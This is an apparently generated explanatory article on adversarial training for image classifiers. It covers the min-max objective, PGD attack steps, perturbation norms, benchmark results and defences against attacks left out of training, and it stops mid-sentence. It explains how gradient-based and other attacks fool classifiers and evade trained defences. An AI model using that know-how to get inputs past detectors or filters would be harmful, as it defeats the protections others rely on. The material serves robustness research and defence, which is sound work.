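# The limits of adversarial training when perturbation bounds and input distributions are not fixed

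## What adversarial training does and what it assumes

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, an algorithm searches a chosen set of alterations to each input for the one that most increases the model's loss (a measure of how wrong its output is). The model then trains on the altered input with the correct label. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, where the evidence is still most thorough.

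Adversarial training guards against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets them wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces early cases to 2004 work on getting junk mail past spam filters. In 2013 two groups, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, independently found an effective way to produce such inputs for neural networks. Training a network requires the gradient of the loss, meaning how the loss changes with each of the model's parameters. The same calculation gives how the loss changes with each pixel of an image. An attacker who adjusts the pixels along this gradient to increase the loss gets an image that looks unchanged to a person but that the network misclassifies. Later groups made physical versions of the attack, using printed eyeglass frames to mislead face recognition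 and black and white stickers to mislead a road-sign classifier.

Ordinary training gives essentially no protection against adversarial attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, includes one undefended network for comparison. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, that network classifies 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly. Its robust accuracy (the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly under a stated attack) is 0.0% when the attacker may shift every colour value by up to 8/255 of its range.

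### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss. Aleksander Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), set out the version that became standard for adversarial training, which minimises the average worst-case loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

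Here $x$ is an image and $y$ its correct label, both drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$; $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$; $L$ is the loss; and $\delta$ is the alteration the attacker adds. The perturbation set $\mathcal{S}$ contains every alteration the attacker may use. The inner maximum is taken over $\delta$ separately for each image and gives the highest loss the attacker can cause. The outer minimum is taken over $\theta$ and makes the average of those losses as small as possible. If $\mathcal{S}$ contains only the zero alteration, the expression reduces to ordinary training.

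Madry and colleagues describe the result as a security guarantee against "a well-defined class of adversaries". The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If the worst-case loss over $\mathcal{S}$ for a single image is below $\log 2$ (about 0.69), the correct class keeps more than half of the probability under every alteration in $\mathcal{S}$, so no attacker who stays inside the set can change the model's prediction for that image. The guarantee doesn't cover alterations outside the set, even ones just past its edge.

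Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in the *RobustBench* paper that finding the exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks under the usual perturbation sets. So practitioners approximate the maximum by searching for it.

### One training step

The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (In this use it climbs the loss; the name comes from descending on the loss with its sign reversed.) One training step, with the settings that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used on CIFAR-10, goes like this:

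1. Take a batch of images and give each one a random starting alteration $\delta^0$ inside $\mathcal{S}$, which here means that no colour value moves by more than 8/255.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the alteration. Keep only its sign, and move every colour value by a step of $\alpha = 2/255$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into $\mathcal{S}$. For this set, projection is just clipping: a value that stood at +7/255 and has moved to +9/255 goes back to +8/255.
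4. Do steps 2 and 3 ten times in all. Ten steps of 2/255 cover a distance of 20/255, while the whole allowed range from −8/255 to +8/255 is 16/255 wide, so the search can reach either side from any start.
5. Freeze the alterations, compute the gradient of the loss on the altered images with respect to $\theta$, and move the parameters a little way downhill.

Steps 2 and 3 together make up the update rule

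$$\delta^{t} = \operatorname{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\, L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),\,y)\big)\Big).$$

An older and cheaper attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of this kind.

The parameter update in step 5 needs justifying because it treats the alteration as fixed, although the best alteration changes with $\theta$. Madry and colleagues justify it with Danskin's theorem: for continuously differentiable functions, the gradient taken at a maximiser of the inner problem gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem requires a true maximiser, but PGD returns only the best point it found. They rely instead on the observation that the adversarial loss fell consistently during their training runs. This is decent evidence that the procedure optimises something close to the stated objective, though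 it can't rule out much worse alterations that gradient-following never reaches.

The search also makes the method computationally intensive, because each of the ten steps needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues put a training iteration at nine times the computation of an ordinary one.

### Threat models and norms

A threat model is a description of what an attacker knows, wants and can change. The main distinction in knowledge is between white-box attackers, who have the model's architecture and parameters and can therefore compute gradients, and black-box attackers, who can only send queries and see the outputs. According to NIST, however, recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and an attacker can also build adversarial examples on a substitute model and use them against the target. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin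 et al., 2026), a draft that is to succeed NIST's taxonomy, includes attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge among its classification headings.

What the attacker can change is the perturbation set, and for images the usual way to specify it is a norm (a measure of the size of an alteration) together with a perturbation bound, $\varepsilon$. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of 32 × 32 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. Three norms are common:

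- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. A bound of 8/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 of them, but each only slightly.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square the changes, add them up, take the root.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget can spend it all on a handful of pixels.

These sets overlap, but neither contains the other. If an attacker changes every colour value by the full 8/255, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 bound of 0.5 that RobustBench uses on the same images. That ℓ2 bound allows a single colour value to change by half its range, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ bound allows. So a model with a guarantee for one of these bounds may have none for the other.

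Croce and colleagues take their thresholds for $\varepsilon$ from earlier work, where researchers chose them so that every altered image in the set should keep its true label. They concede that resistance to small norm-bounded changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and they list other candidate sets, such as spatial distortions and colour shifts. The choice is harder outside images. Text, for example, is discrete, and as NIST notes, an adversarial text has to preserve the meaning of the original, which no simple norm on characters or words measures.

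### Methods with the same structure

Several other defences keep the shape of the objective and change one part of it. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, splits the loss into two terms:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \beta\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises differences between the model's outputs on the clean image and on the worst altered version, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. Raising it generally lowers clean accuracy and, over some range, raises robust accuracy. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song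 and colleagues, 2025) reports that raising $\beta$ from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%, while robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with $\beta = 3$ and then fell slightly.

A failed PGD search does not prove that no harmful alteration exists. Certified defences address this weakness by proving a limit on how bad any alteration in the set can be. In randomised smoothing, the defender adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and returns the class that the model picks most often. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the model picks the top class with probability $p$ above one half, then no alteration with ℓ2 length below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the certified radius is about 0.64. Formal verification analyses the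 network itself, using logic solvers or interval-like approximations. NIST lists its drawbacks as computational demands, poor scaling and a restricted range of supported operations.

One RobustBench entry, a small five-layer network, has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24%, and the strongest attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies within a gap of less than half a point, which is far more certainty than any other model on the list offers. The drawback is low accuracy on clean images, of which the network classifies only 44.73% correctly. The proof also applies only to the chosen perturbation set, so it removes doubt about whether the attacks were strong enough but gives no guarantee against attacks of another kind.

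Distributionally robust optimisation moves the worst case from single inputs to the whole distribution:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{Q:\,d(Q,P)\le\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

Distributionally robust optimization trains a model to do well on every distribution $Q$ within a distance $\rho$ of the training distribution $P$. If the distance $d$ limits how far each input may move, with labels held fixed, this is adversarial training with $\rho$ as the perturbation bound $\varepsilon$. If $d$ limits only the average movement, the adversary can move some inputs a long way and leave the rest unchanged. Of the methods that directly address changing inputs, distributionally robust optimization is the most similar to adversarial training, but the defender must still choose $\rho$ and the kind of distance before training, much as with $\varepsilon$.

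### Results when the conditions hold

RobustBench is close to an ideal setting for adversarial training because its tests use the same perturbation set as training and images from the same source. It scores models with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks: two variants of PGD with automatic step sizes, one attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and one that uses only queries to the model. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The score is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, since an untried attack might break more images.

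On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, the leading model, from Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. The 2017 method of Madry and colleagues has 44.04% robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) counted 98 defended models on the leaderboard for this test, none newer than 2024.

Two higher figures have been reported. MeanSparse, a variant of the leading model, reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its design cuts that to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks it second. Wu and colleagues reported 74.97% under AutoAttack in 2025 using a different network architecture, a vision transformer, but this result is not in the table. Newer work has brought small gains at fixed model size. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses internal features of an image generator as an extra training signal and raises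 one mid-sized network from 67.31% to 67.86%. The best robust accuracy is therefore around 74 or 75%, and roughly a quarter of test images are still misclassified in a setting that suits the defence about as well as any could.

A robust accuracy of 100% may be the wrong standard. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90% regardless of compute. They then showed people the altered images that fooled their best model. From this small study, they estimate that human accuracy also tops out near 90%, because about a tenth of the altered images no longer look like their labeled class. If so, the best models are about 15 points short of what is achievable. Matching human accuracy through scale alone would still take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations by their estimate, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips.

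Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Bunzel found that the defended CIFAR-10 models were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on clean images than undefended networks of the same or a closely related architecture. The average gap was 12.01 points when the comparison was with the best undefended classifier of any design.

### Five assumptions

The figures above depend on conditions that the min-max objective takes for granted. Each of them corresponds to some part of the formula.

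- The defender knows the perturbation set. Someone has to write $\mathcal{S}$ down before training starts, and real attackers don't consult it. NIST recounts a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web-page images that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had not optimised anything; they had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring.
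- The set has a bound, and the right answer is the same everywhere inside it. With no bound the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and training the model to go on answering "cat" would be a mistake. The invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found suggest that even 8/255 is slightly too generous for CIFAR-10.
- Use resembles training. The average in the objective runs over $\mathcal{D}$, so a low worst-case loss is a fact about inputs from $\mathcal{D}$. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on most of the shifted image collections they tried, even as it improved resistance to attacks.
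- The attack used in training is about as strong as the real one. PGD finds a lower bound on the inner maximum, and when the search is weak, a model can look safe merely because the search failed. RobustBench includes four published defences from 2019 and 2020 whose robust accuracy under AutoAttack is below 2%. Another model dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators added adversarial examples built on a related model. For norm-bounded attacks on images this is probably the condition that researchers have under the best control, since they now have a standard battery of strong attacks and a habit of designing adaptive attacks (attacks tuned against the particular defence).
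- One party controls the model and its inputs. The objective has a single $\theta$ and a single loss, and the organisation that minimises it also collects the data, runs the simulated attack and decides when to retrain. The attacker enters only as $\delta$, a change to one input after everything else is settled.

Papers on image models rarely discuss the last of these assumptions, presumably because it's trivially true of a benchmark. It doesn't hold in a decentralised dynamic system, a set of interacting agents that has no single controller and whose membership, links and behaviour change over time.

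Cars that share sensor data are one example. Each car broadcasts a list of the objects its cameras and radar have detected, so a car approaching a blind corner can learn about a cyclist it can't see. The cars come from different manufacturers and run different software versions, and a car's neighbours may all change within a minute or so. A hostile car can report a pedestrian who isn't there, and that false report is not a small change to a true one in any norm. The sender may be a Byzantine agent, which can send any message and can send different messages to different neighbours.

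Suppose a company's purchasing agent, built on a language model, asks a supplier's agent for a quote and passes the result to a bank's payment agent. Other organizations' systems write almost everything the purchasing agent reads. The supplier can replace its model overnight without telling anyone, which changes the purchasing agent's inputs even though nobody has attacked it. The supplier's agent may also bargain hard or mislead, purely in its owner's interest. The engineers who train the purchasing agent can choose its parameters and simulate any attacks they think of, but they don't control the other two agents.

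## Attacks outside the trained perturbation set

A real attacker can use alterations outside the perturbation set $\mathcal{S}$. Researchers can test the effect on image benchmarks by training a model against one kind of alteration and attacking it with another. Some protection usually carries over, but almost none does against certain attacks. Part of the reason is geometric and can be seen even in a linear classifier.

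### Why protection depends on the norm

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the products and predicts a class from the sign of the total. Its margin is that total, counted as positive when the prediction is right. An attacker who may add any $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$ can lower the margin by at most

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} |w\cdot\delta| \;=\; \varepsilon\,\|w\|_q, \qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

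The norm on the right is the dual of the attacker's norm. An ℓ∞ attacker moves every feature by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction, so the damage is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. An ℓ1 attacker does the most damage by changing only the feature whose weight has the largest absolute value, so the other weights don't affect the result. Resisting ℓ∞ attacks therefore requires keeping the sum of the absolute weights small, while resisting ℓ1 attacks requires spreading the weight across features so that no single weight is large.

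Suppose each input in one class has one strong feature of value 1 and 100 weak features of value 0.08, and inputs in the other class have the negatives of these values. One attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and another has an ℓ1 budget of 2.

| Weight on the strong feature | Weight on each weak feature | Margin without attack | Margin after ℓ∞ 0.1 | Margin after ℓ1 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | −1 |
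| 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The classifier that uses only the strong feature barely notices the ℓ∞ attack, but the ℓ1 attacker can flip that one feature from 1 to −1. Using only the weak features gives the opposite result. The classifier in the last row uses both and survives both attacks. (Its weights sum to 21, so the ℓ∞ attack costs 2.1, and its largest weight is 1, so the ℓ1 attack costs 2.)

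Choosing those weights requires knowing both budgets. With weight 1 on the strong feature and $v$ on each weak one, the margins after the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks are $0.9-2v$ and $8v-1$ respectively (for $v$ up to 1), so $v$ has to lie between 0.125 and 0.45. If the ℓ∞ budget rises to 0.16, the ℓ∞ margin becomes $0.84-8v$ and no value of $v$ works. No other classifier can resist both attacks either, because the ℓ∞ attacker can turn $(1, 0.08, \dots)$ into $(1, -0.08, \dots)$, and the ℓ1 attacker can turn an input of the other class, $(-1, -0.08, \dots)$, into the same point.

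*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves a noisy version of this result. In its model, the strong feature agrees with the label with some fixed probability, and each weak feature is Gaussian with variance 1 and a small mean $\eta$ whose sign matches the label. With an ℓ∞ budget of $2\eta$ and an ℓ1 budget of 2, every classifier has an average error of at least 1/2 across the two attacks, which is no better than always predicting the same label. The paper also proves a similar, slightly weaker limit for ℓ∞ noise paired with small rotations and shifts. A model can resist shifts by ignoring every position the strong feature might move to, but then it must rely on the weak features, which ℓ∞ noise can override.

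These distributions are much simpler than photographs, as Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge, so experiments are needed to test whether the trade-off in the theorems also applies to real image classifiers.

### Tests with attacks left out of training

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark for testing models against attacks they were not trained on. One motivating case was online advertising, where advertisers alter the pixels of ads to get past blockers trained on earlier ads. The researchers adversarially trained 48 models and tested them with eight attacks, mostly on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Three of the attacks were norm-bounded. The other five warped the image (Elastic), altered the coefficients of its compressed form (JPEG), or covered it with fog, snow or patterned noise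 (Gabor). These attacks are optimised. In Snow, for example, the attacker uses gradients to set the intensity of the flakes.

Their score for one attack compares the defended model with a specialist:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

The numerator is the sum of model $M$'s accuracies under attack $A$ at six attack sizes. The denominator is the same sum for the best models trained against $A$, so a score near 100 means that $M$ does about as well against $A$ as models trained for it. The overall score is the average over ℓ1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor.

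An undefended network scored 14.0. Training against ℓ∞ attacks raised the average to 42.3 at a bound of 4 (on the 0–255 colour scale), but the average fell to 31.8 at a bound of 32. Over the same range, the score against ℓ∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, so anyone who tested only with those attacks would have picked one of the worse models. Training against ℓ2 attacks gave a better average, 50.7, but lowered clean accuracy by about ten points. Adversarial training therefore gives a fair amount of protection against attacks it never included, but still falls well short of the specialists' scores, which were above 80 for every attack.

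Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues later rebuilt the benchmark in a revision of the paper, also listed as *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (2023). It has nineteen attacks, and its main score is plain accuracy averaged over eight of them on the full ImageNet dataset. A standard ResNet-50 scored 1.6%. Training it against ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 raised the score to 10.0% but lowered clean accuracy from 76.1% to 54.5%. ℓ2 training raised the score to 13.9% and lowered clean accuracy to 56.1%.

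Some newer networks beat both of these without any adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-large scored 19.2%, although an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255 reduced its accuracy to zero. DINOv2, which was trained without labels on a very large image collection, scored highest, at between 27 and 28%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the networks also differ in age. Of two ConvNeXt networks with 89 million parameters, the undefended one scored 9.7% and the adversarially trained base version scored 22.3%.

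Accuracy also varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. A vision transformer trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 52.6% accuracy under the JPEG attack but only 11.9% under Pixel, which makes the image blocky, and 8.1% under Kaleidoscope, which overlays coloured polygons. Nearly the reverse was true of DINOv2, which had 46.2% accuracy under Kaleidoscope and 14.3% under JPEG.

### Bounds that contain a change of label

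Enlarging the training bound to cover attackers who may exceed it creates two problems. Kang and colleagues found that the largest ℓ∞ bounds gave worse protection against every other kind of attack. More fundamentally, a large enough set contains images whose correct label has changed, as in the cat and dog example.

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ bound of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so a model that resisted every alteration in the set would have to give all images the same label. Smaller bounds can also allow changes to the true label, because a few well-placed strokes can turn one handwritten digit into another. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, use the term "invariance-based adversarial example" for an altered input whose true label has changed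 while the model's prediction has not, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes a classifier with a certified accuracy of 87%, meaning a proof that no alteration within the bound could change its correct answer on 87% of test images. On images altered within that bound to change what people saw in them, the model agreed with people on 60% of one set and 12% of another. The proof was correct, but the model made errors on these images because it kept its original answers after the correct ones had changed.

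Robust accuracy can't reveal this failure because the test compares each prediction with the original image's label, so a model that ignores a real change of digit is scored as correct. The effect is milder on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where Bartoldson and colleagues judged that roughly a tenth of successful attack images no longer matched their original label. Because of this failure, a defender who is unsure of the attacker's budget can't ensure safety by choosing a large one.

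### Training on several attacks at once

Another approach is to keep each perturbation set small but train on more sets. Tramèr and Boneh tried two versions, both of which run a separate attack for every perturbation type on every training image. The "max" version trains on the altered image with the highest loss, and the "avg" version trains on all of them.

On CIFAR-10 and MNIST (small images of handwritten digits), models trained on several attacks together usually made 5–10% more errors against each attack than a model trained for that attack alone. That loss seems acceptable, but one case was much worse. A model trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together on MNIST kept only 52% accuracy under attacks that don't use gradients. Training against ℓ∞ noise had flattened the gradients that the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks relied on. Those attacks then produced few useful training examples, so the model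 only appeared robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations.

The other difficulty is that running every attack multiplies the training time by the number of attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) combines ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks into one search that, at each step, follows whichever norm increases the model's loss the most. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (Madaan, Shin and Hwang, 2020) trains on one randomly chosen perturbation type at a time and adds a network that learns to generate useful training noise.

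Neither approach guarantees robustness to attacks not used in training. When Kang and colleagues trained on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together, which took twice the computation of ℓ2 alone, the average score on unforeseen attacks rose only from 50.7 to 50.9. Kaufmann and colleagues report a much larger gain for the noise-generating method, from 21.4% to 51.1% on the CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark. But the baseline looks wrong, and the real gain is probably closer to five points than thirty, because plain ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training of the same architecture score 45.8% and 41.5% elsewhere in the same paper. Plain training with many extra generated images also reaches about 51%.

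An attacker can also combine perturbation types. Tramèr and Boneh consider an attacker who splits a budget between two types, for example by using a fraction of the allowed ℓ∞ noise and the remaining fraction of the allowed rotation. Splitting between two norm-bounded attacks on a linear model gains nothing, because the damage is a weighted average of the damage from each attack alone. For noise combined with rotation, they prove that the mixture can be stronger than either attack alone, and they find the same in experiments on trained networks. An attacker who can use both attacks at full strength does better still. In the worked example, the classifier with weights 1 and 0.2 remains correct under each attack alone, but under both at full strength its margin is 2.6 − 2.1 − 2 = −1.5.

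### Measuring distance as people see it

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, try to avoid listing attacks at all. Their perturbation set is meant to contain every change too small for a person to notice. Nobody can compute that set, so they approximate it with a neural network. They feed two images through the network, collect the normalised internal activations $\phi$ from all its layers, and measure

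$$d(x,\tilde x)=\|\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde x)\|_2.$$

Perceptual adversarial training is the usual min-max procedure with the constraint $d(x,\tilde x)\le\varepsilon$, where $d$ is a perceptual distance. In a test of how well $d$ matches human vision, people saw pairs of images in quick succession and said whether the two were the same. Across seven attacks at three strengths each, an attack's average distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference.

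The main measure is union accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every attack in a list, which allows the attacker to choose the best attack for each image. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞, ℓ2, spatial and recolouring attacks, union accuracy was 1.0% for ℓ∞ training, 21.4% for "max" training on all four attacks, and 27.8% for perceptual training, which used none of them. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, with JPEG attacks added, perceptual training reached 32.5%, against 12.3% for ℓ2 training. The tradeoff for the perceptually trained CIFAR-10 model was lower accuracy on clean images (71.6%) and under the ℓ∞ attack (28.7%, against 49.0% for an ℓ∞-trained model).

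How much of this counts as protection against unseen attacks is debatable. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, point out that the perceptual set already contains a large part of the other attack sets, so the test attacks were mostly inside the trained set. On Kaufmann and colleagues' broader list of attacks, which is a harder test, the gain was smaller, with 26.2% for perceptual training against 22.6% for the best norm-bounded training. The perceptual set also excludes visible attacks, such as stickers, by design.

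The method is also vulnerable to attacks inside its own perturbation set. Laidlaw and colleagues' strongest attack, which searches within the perceptual distance, cut the accuracy of their best CIFAR-10 model to 9.8% and of their best ImageNet model to 2.4%. The CIFAR-10 attack used half the bound used in training, so its perturbations weren't too large for the training assumptions. A more likely cause is the search used during training, which takes less computation than the attack's.

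Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, doubt that the perceptual distance is what helps. They note that a network's internal layers respond mostly to the main object in a picture, so a perceptual budget encourages changes to the background. Their training attack has no hard bound and maximises

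$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)-\lambda\|\delta\|_2,$$

where $\lambda$ follows the same schedule for every image. The search makes large changes to images the model classifies confidently and hardly any to those it already gets wrong. They report average accuracy on unseen attacks 5.9 points above comparable methods on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 points above on the ImageNet subset. An average is an easier target than union accuracy, since a model can raise it while remaining helpless against one attack. Even so, the result suggests that letting the size of the change vary between images matters at least as much as modelling human vision.

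### Penalising variation in the model's outputs

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal also ask when training against a source set $S$ can protect against a larger target set $T$ that the defender has never seen. Their answer uses a quantity they call variation. If $h(x)$ is the vector of features that the network computes from an input, its variation over a set $N$ is

$$\mathcal V(h,N)=\mathbb E_{x}\Big[\max_{a,\,b\,\in\,N(x)}\big\|h(a)-h(b)\big\|\Big],$$

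the average distance between the two most different outputs that an attacker can produce from the same image. The worst input in $S$ and the worst input in $T$ both lie in $T$, so their features differ by at most the variation over $T$. If the loss and the final classifier can amplify a difference in features by factors of at most $\rho$ and $\sigma$, then

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,\mathcal V(h,T).$$

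The defender can't measure variation over an unknown $T$. The argument therefore relies on an expansion function $s$, which is increasing and satisfies $s(0)=0$ and $\mathcal V(h,T)\le s(\mathcal V(h,S))$ for every model in the class. If such a function exists, lowering the variation over $S$ also lowers the bound on variation over $T$, even if the defender doesn't know $s$.

In the linear example, the function $s(v)=20v$ bounds the variation under the ℓ1 attack, where $v$ is the variation over the ℓ∞ source set. The largest weight can't exceed the sum of the weights, so an ℓ1 budget of 2 can move the output at most 20 times as far as an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. Ordinary training has no such function in general, because its source set contains only the unaltered image, over which the variation is always zero. Nobody has proved that such a function exists for deep networks. Dai and colleagues measured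 variation in 315 saved versions of a network for each source set and found that a straight line with a modest slope bounded all of them, but only for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sets.

In practice, Dai and colleagues add $\lambda$ times the variation over $S$ to the adversarial training loss. For a small network trained on ℓ∞ attacks, this penalty raised CIFAR-10 union accuracy from 2.48% to 12.59% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.83% to 72.91%. With ℓ2 training, it raised accuracy under a spatial attack from 0.76% to 34.40%. With perceptual training, it raised accuracy under the strongest perceptual attack from 9.8% to 30.8%, but union accuracy only from 27.8% to 28.8%. They concede that the bound can be loose and can poorly predict the loss under an actual unseen attack, so the experiments are better evidence for the penalty than the theorem is.

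### Adding attacks as they appear

Instead of trying to anticipate every attack, a defender can update the model when a new one becomes known. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) study this approach in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. They set a strict limit on the worst-case loss over all known attacks and a looser limit for a set grace period after the defender discovers a new attack. An attacker who keeps a method secret can use it before that period begins.

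One method trains a model against one attack first, then fine-tunes it briefly on each new one. Without precautions, the model loses robustness to earlier attacks. A CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ2 attacks had 2.08% accuracy under StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels slightly. Fine-tuning on StAdv raised that to 54.5% but lowered accuracy under ℓ2 attacks from 69.7% to 45.45%. After further fine-tuning on ℓ∞ and then on recolouring attacks, accuracy under StAdv fell to 3.93%.

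They counter this with a penalty on how far an attack can move the logits, the raw class scores that the network outputs. The reasoning is similar to that for variation. If two attacks can each move the logits only slightly from their values on the clean image, both losses stay close to the clean loss and therefore to each other. This bound holds even if neither attack's set contains the other's. The penalty raised StAdv accuracy after the last round from 3.93% to 25.77%. Replaying old attacks during fine-tuning helped more, giving 44.81% alone and 58.5% with the penalty.

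The model trained with replay and the penalty reached a union accuracy of 34.92% over the four attacks after 26.86 hours of training. Training from scratch on all four with the "max" strategy reached 37.44% in 61.09 hours. Training from scratch also did better on CIFAR-100 and a ten-class ImageNet subset. The method's main advantage is that each update took only about three hours. However, the three updates on new attacks added surprisingly little, less than four points, to the 31.27% union accuracy that the penalised model already had after training only on ℓ2 attacks.

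Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues also took models trained on a single attack and tested them against a list of twelve. These recent results show which attacks still work. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for a network trained on ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 with no penalty, with the logit penalty, and with a penalty that takes less compute and uses random noise instead of an optimised attack.

| Attack | ℓ∞ training alone | With logit penalty | With random-noise penalty |
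|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (used in training) | 50.98% | 51.47% | 40.59% |
| StAdv | 6.34% | 19.50% | 42.25% |
| Pixel | 20.57% | 22.78% | 26.57% |
| Snow | 36.79% | 37.94% | 33.40% |
| Kaleidoscope | 39.44% | 39.88% | 38.43% |
| Elastic | 51.00% | 49.82% | 49.21% |
| Glitch | 75.94% | 73.57% | 67.08% |
| Worst of all twelve for each image | 1.31% | 5.52% | 8.36% |

Both penalties help considerably against StAdv but barely help against Pixel, Snow and Kaleidoscope, and Pixel still defeats the model on about three images in four. The ranking of attacks doesn't transfer between datasets. Glitch, which shifts the colours in horizontal bars, is the weakest attack in this table, yet it cut the accuracy of Kaufmann and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained vision transformer to 13.8% on ImageNet. An attacker who can choose among all twelve attacks still gets a wrong answer on more than nine images in ten, counting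 those the model misclassifies without any attack.

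## Inputs whose distribution changes

A model's inputs can change even without an attacker. When a hospital buys a new scanner, someone moves a camera, or winter comes, the inputs may no longer resemble the training data. Whether the model stays accurate on new inputs that nobody has tampered with is a separate question from whether it still resists attacks on them.

A model can classify most images correctly after a distribution shift and still misclassify almost every image under adversarial attack. CARD-Deck, which led RobustBench's ranking for noisy, blurred and otherwise degraded images, classifies 96.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly and 83.5% after a range of distribution shifts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, attacked it with ℓ∞ perturbations and measured a robust accuracy of 1.0% on the original images and 0.5% on the shifted ones.

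### A ceiling on the damage

A short calculation limits how much robustness a shift can destroy. Take a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and let

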